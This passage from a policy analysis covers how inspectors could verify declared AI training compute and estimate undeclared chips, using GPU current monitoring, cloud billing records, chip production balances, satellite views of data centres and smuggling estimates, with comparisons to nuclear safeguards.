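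Detecting training is most informative when an operator has declared only inference. The operator in the cluster example has declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, so inspectors would expect to detect some and need to know whether it is the training the operator declared.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns only the pattern of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors do not need examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 GPU, with inference and idling as the permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had placed among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

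If that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence. Inspectors could also reasonably ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run would affect thousands at a time. They would still need to test many chips to learn how often false alarms occur together.

The monitor also needs a complete set of example recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. An operator with hundreds of programs could easily forget one, and every software update might require new recordings. Kimpson found that poor recordings can also make a monitor too insensitive, and suggested running a known training job from time to time to check that the monitor still responds.

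### Checking the declared figure

All three methods rely on the declared operations being correct. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators check a model's training compute by estimating it in several ways and comparing the results.

The parameter-based estimate assumes six operations per parameter per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. Meta used 16,384 H100s, so at an assumed 40 per cent utilisation the run should have taken about 67 days. If the company's records showed 15 days, the number of chips, the number of tokens or some other figure would have to be wrong.

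Regulators can also infer chip-hours from the energy the company reports. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Benchmark scores offer a rougher check, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better.

Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two in honest cases. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. These margins avoid accusing honest companies and can still expose a large false statement about a single model, but they are far too wide for checking the cluster's total. If a company declared 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the true total was twice that, the declaration would leave out 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 31 times the EU threshold. The comparison checks the correctness of declarations, so a company could pass it for every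 model it declared while leaving another one off the list.

Most of the numbers in the comparison also come from the company itself. Cloud providers, which rent chips to AI companies, keep separate records for billing. They know how many chips a customer used, for how long, and whether fast connections linked them. From this they can calculate an upper limit on the customer's training, although they may not know the chips' utilisation.

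*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that foreign cloud providers that buy American chips calculate each customer's compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, utilisation and active time, and check the total against the chip-hours billed. Providers would report the results to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year. The billing check would reveal a missing customer or a wrong number of hours, but not a wrong utilisation figure, because customers normally pay the same for a chip-hour however well they use the chip.

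Outside records are less independent when the AI company owns the data centre. The EU would have trouble obtaining them, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting records of averages and totals instead of a log for every chip, because hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour.

Ansari rates cloud billing records and coarse power metering as usable now. Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct, but it would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies to report their own compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check those reports.

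Network traffic is another possible source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would keep the data and later show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would not have to read the data themselves, and they could check which work the chips did without first estimating the chips' efficiency.

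In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a record that identifies every individual calculation by a model, with inspectors re-running a random sample. Cankaya argues that totals are not enough because neither a model's training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would show whether an operator had followed more specific rules, such as running only approved models. Keeping and checking this record would be much more demanding than estimating capacity, and the design is still a working draft.

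Even detailed records would produce mismatches, which might come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software. Cankaya cites the false conclusions about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The proposed safeguard is to test the system beforehand to learn which errors it normally produces. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, ending in a finding of either technical error or deliberate violation.

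## Estimating AI chips outside declared data centres

Compute accounting works only at data centres that inspectors know about. A government or company could pass every check at its declared sites and train a model somewhere else, so inspectors also need to know how many capable chips exist that no declaration covers. They can estimate this with a balance, as they did for Iraq's precursor chemicals:

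chips outside declared sites = chips made − chips broken or scrapped − chips at declared sites

Inspectors can count the chips at declared sites, but the number of chips made has to come from the manufacturers or from estimates of their output. Inspectors should subtract broken chips from that number only if they have proof that the chips broke, as with spoiled molasses.

Subtracting the chips in declared data centres from the total sold will always leave some chips that nobody has hidden, because they are still on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. It assumed that chips start operating three months after they are sold. On those figures, about 4 million H100-equivalents would have been outside working data centres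 at that date, even if every owner had been honest.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power. Epoch calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

### Counting the world's chips

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI usually divides their revenue by an estimated price. Nvidia, the largest seller, reported $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025. Epoch uses the company's comments to investors to split such figures among Nvidia's chip models, then divides each model's share by its price. The result depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch calculates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. That would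 be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but 4.2 million at $30,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel, so the total number of chips is only 2 per cent too low. But a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model underestimates total computing power by about 7 per cent, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, even though Nvidia is the company whose sales Epoch is most confident about.

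Chip volumes are harder to estimate for other manufacturers. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates how much Google spends on them and divides this by a price based on production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch relies on outside analysts for Huawei and is least confident about Amazon. Most of its 90 per cent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

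Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Manufacturer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

A range of 1.5 times either way would put Google's figure between about 650,000 and 1.5 million.

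These figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total sales kept growing at that rate, the world total would have reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, double the figure nine months earlier.

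Inspectors with access to factories would not have to work from company accounts. An advanced AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Each of these gives a ceiling. For packaging it is

chips made ≤ wafers packaged × chips per wafer × share that work

Some of these ceilings are much more useful than others. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both the memory and the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers. The wafer supply would have allowed about eight times as many chips as the four companies made, so it sets no useful limit. The packaging and memory supplies would have allowed at most about a ninth more, so these are the inputs worth counting,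 as molasses was at the yeast factory.

The packaging ceiling is only as accurate as the last term in the formula, the share of chips that work. If a plant told inspectors that 90 per cent of its chips work when its engineers had raised this to 95, it could divert more than 5 per cent of its output without any discrepancy in the wafer count. The ceiling also becomes looser whenever packaging plants expand faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that does this packaging, went on expanding through 2025.

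### Three per cent of the world's chips

An error of 3 per cent would be very good for an estimate of this kind. Three per cent of 20 million is 600,000 H100-equivalents. Over 90 days, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do

600,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips within the 3 per cent error could therefore complete seven such runs in three months. Some newer models have probably needed more compute, since the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. But the same chips could also complete a run five times the size of Grok 4's in three months.

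Reversing the calculation shows how accurate the balance would have to be. The table gives how many chips are needed to complete one run in 90 days. Its power figures assume about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the ratio at a large data centre in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic.

| Size of hidden run | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 20 million | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
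| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 0.008% | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 0.08% | 26 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 81,000 | 0.4% | 130 MW |

The assumed 40 per cent utilisation is high for 8-bit training. At the 18 per cent achieved in training DeepSeek-V3, a run the size of Grok 4's would need 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9 per cent of the world total. No published estimate of world production is nearly that accurate, so subtracting declared chips from the total cannot rule out a hidden run. If the total doubled to 40 million chips, the same percentage error would represent twice as many chips.

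The balance could still rule out a larger secret stock. If inspectors could account for all but 3 per cent of the world's chips, no one could be hiding more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 700,000 or so at New Carlisle. Whether that limit is low enough depends on what a treaty prohibits.

### Which countries have the chips

A treaty would more likely require a balance for each country, which adds imports and exports to the calculation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counted individual clusters, found in 2025 that 75 per cent of the performance it could identify was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats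 figures for Chinese clusters as lower limits because public information about them is incomplete.

Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI computing power using different methods, and compared results only after both had finished. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis estimated that the work China's chips have to do requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are running at any moment, and so also arrived at a total of 2.8 million.

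As in South Africa, comparing two estimates is a better test when neither analyst knows the other's answer. But the agreement is partly luck. The demand-side analysis put the share of chips in use at 10 to 30 per cent, and that range alone gives a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The demand-side analyst acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. The first analyst was confident only that the first estimate was right to within an order of magnitude.

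A national total also doesn't separate where chips are from who uses them. An inspector looking for a hidden data centre in China would leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but an inspector checking how much training those companies could do would include them. Ownership differs from both location and use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but they build data centres in many countries and rent out much of what they own.

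### Finding a data centre from the outside

Even if inspectors cannot account for every chip, a large cluster needs a building, electricity and cooling, each of which limits how many chips a site can hold.

National electricity figures are too coarse to reveal undeclared AI chips. AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would need 130 megawatts, around 1 per cent of that or less. Subtracting known users from the total would fail for the same reason it failed when CIA analysts tried it for the Urals. The power supply to a particular site is much more informative. A building with a 30-megawatt connection and no generators of its own cannot run 81,000 H100-equivalents.

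Satellites can show much of the equipment that brings power in and takes heat out. Epoch AI looks for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling units with large fans beside the building or on its roof. Warehouses can be just as big, but they have loading bays around the edges. Epoch then estimates the power used by the computing equipment:

computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

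The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a local permit.

Other sites have been harder to assess. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

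Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing a site's estimated power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. It often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. At a site the size of New Carlisle, an error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate alone would put the count off by 280,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three training runs the size of Grok 4's. Satellite images are therefore much better for finding a site than for checking how many chips it holds.

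Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's argument from late 2024 that images are of limited use because they reveal so little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The federation accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but it found that images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis contradicted some of the companies' announcements about construction. An inspector could likewise use images to test a declaration about when a building was finished or how far it had grown.

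No treaty yet requires countries to declare their AI data centres, so the closest substitute for a list of declared sites is a public survey. Epoch's survey began with 13 sites in the United States that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide because the survey's analysts have to estimate both the computing power at the sites they have found and the world total.

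If about 40 million H100-equivalents were in operation, the missing 54 per cent would be more than 21 million, and even the most favourable end of the range would leave over 8 million. Hardly any of these chips are likely to be secret. The survey concentrates on the United States and on data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. An 81,000-chip cluster would be only slightly above that size, and a 16,000-chip cluster well below it. Smaller data centres may also be in ordinary city buildings, with none of the features that analysts look for. Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training can be spread over many sites, so an estimate that counts only large sites could miss every chip involved.

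### Smuggled chips as a test of the balance

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied many anyway. The smuggling is a good test of the balance because journalists, prosecutors, customs officers and chip companies have been trying to find the same missing chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world total and close to the 600,000 in the earlier example. Smuggling causes errors in accounting for where chips are, because smuggled chips are not at their recorded locations. It does not affect estimates of production, since the manufacturers sold the chips and recorded the revenue.

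Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One began with chips that had allegedly left the legal supply chain, and allowed for false allegations and undetected cases. The other began with the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two should give the same answer.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
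|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch, from diverted chips | To 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch, from dealers | To 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | To 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed the centre's method and some of its numbers for the dealers. Several cases also appear in both of Epoch's calculations. Epoch averaged the two sets of results, which narrows the combined range as if their errors were unrelated and makes its low end higher than that of either calculation. If the same gap in the reporting has skewed both, the true range is wider.

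Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch estimated this share at between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have correctly identified 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. More court cases would improve the count of identified chips but would not settle the detection rate.

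Even the known cases are uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This chip balance, drawn up by the manufacturer for a single company, left about 50,000 chips unexplained. They would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s, more than enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But chips missing from the catalogue have not necessarily gone to China, and Epoch's low estimate for this case is zero.

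A later investigation by The Information, described in Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped to move around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. Reuters could not verify this. The alleged shipments were of H100s, H200s and some older A100s. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites seem to have been mostly Blackwells, so the two sets may hardly overlap. Epoch's list of allegations came to 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the new allegation would nearly double that total if it is separate from those on the list and the shipments took place by the end of 2025.

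Customs records offer another check, since one country's exports should match the other's imports. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison works only if at least one country records the shipments correctly. In October 2026 Malaysian officials seized 30 servers that shippers had declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If the servers had got through and both countries had recorded them as electrical components, neither country's server figures would have included them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, warned that its count from public records almost certainly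 understated the number of diverted chips.

The estimate for this one route ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.3 million is enough for 16 clusters that could each repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days. The balance still establishes that the amount is large, and a figure of only a few thousand would be hard to reconcile with the evidence.

### Tracking chips from the factory

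A balance would be far more accurate if someone had recorded where each chip went when it was new. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) includes this kind of tracking as one of three parts of a system for verifying rules on AI training. Chips would log traces of their work, inspectors would check the logs of a sample, and the countries that produce chips would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up an untracked stock. The first two parts depend on the third, because inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

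Shavit recognised that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might not be able to find, and that these would set a lower limit on the size of training run the system could detect. By the end of 2025, total sales had reached 20 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, chips from before 2026 will shrink as a share of the stock, as Shavit expected for older chips, to about 40 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after three. But their number will fall only as they wear out, and a small fraction of 20 million would still be enough for a large run.

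Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. Power meters and network recorders are useful only where inspectors have installed them, so for hidden sites Baker and colleagues rely more on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. The National Research Council came to a similar view of secret nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

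Another view is that the political problem comes first, since manufacturers can already trace many chips by serial number but governments have not agreed who should track them. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had sent to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte identified the customer from the serial numbers. The company said it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. Its records were enough to trace the rack to the Malaysian customer, but nobody had been responsible for checking that it stayed there.

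Governments along the route have different laws and interests. The Rakyat Post says Malaysia lacks specific laws against physically re-exporting chips. A Malaysian minister asked Nvidia to disclose its customers in the country. Singapore prosecutes fraud by chip buyers but does not enforce American export controls. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China. ChinaTalk's analyst argues that the United States should also require cloud companies to identify their customers, and that estimating China's computing power should not have taken so much guesswork.

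A treaty between China and the United States might remove some of these obstacles, because both would have a reason to help with the count. It could also create a new obstacle, because each side would have to show the other where its chips are, including any that its armed forces use, whereas export controls need only the seller's records.

### Chips and nuclear material

Some features of the chip industry should make verification easier than it is for nuclear material. Five companies design most of the world's AI chips, and most of those chips pass through one manufacturer's packaging plants. Large clusters are also conspicuous. A cluster that could repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days would use more than 400 times as much electricity as the centrifuge plant in the National Research Council's comparison. Nearly all of that electricity would become heat, about half as much as the plutonium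 reactor in the comparison gives off. However, finding a data centre is less suspicious than finding a secret reactor, because the data centre is probably an ordinary business.

Chips also wear out. Epoch thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, so an owner would have to keep replacing a hidden stock, and each purchase would risk detection. Plutonium and enriched uranium remain usable for far longer, so old gaps in the accounts still matter. Nobody has fully accounted for the world's highly enriched uranium either.

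The greatest difference is that the number of chips that matters changes quickly, whereas the IAEA can keep its significant quantities fixed because the physics of a bomb does not change. If the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and inspectors can account for all but 3 per cent of it, the amount they might be missing grows at the same rate, from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 1.5 million after one year and 3.75 million after two.

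Developers may meanwhile learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, the chips missing from the balance after two years could train 25 times as many models of a given ability as those missing at the start, even if the inspectors' percentage error stayed the same. A limit on hidden chips therefore needs a date, and inspectors would have to recalculate both how many chips could be missing and what those chips could train.
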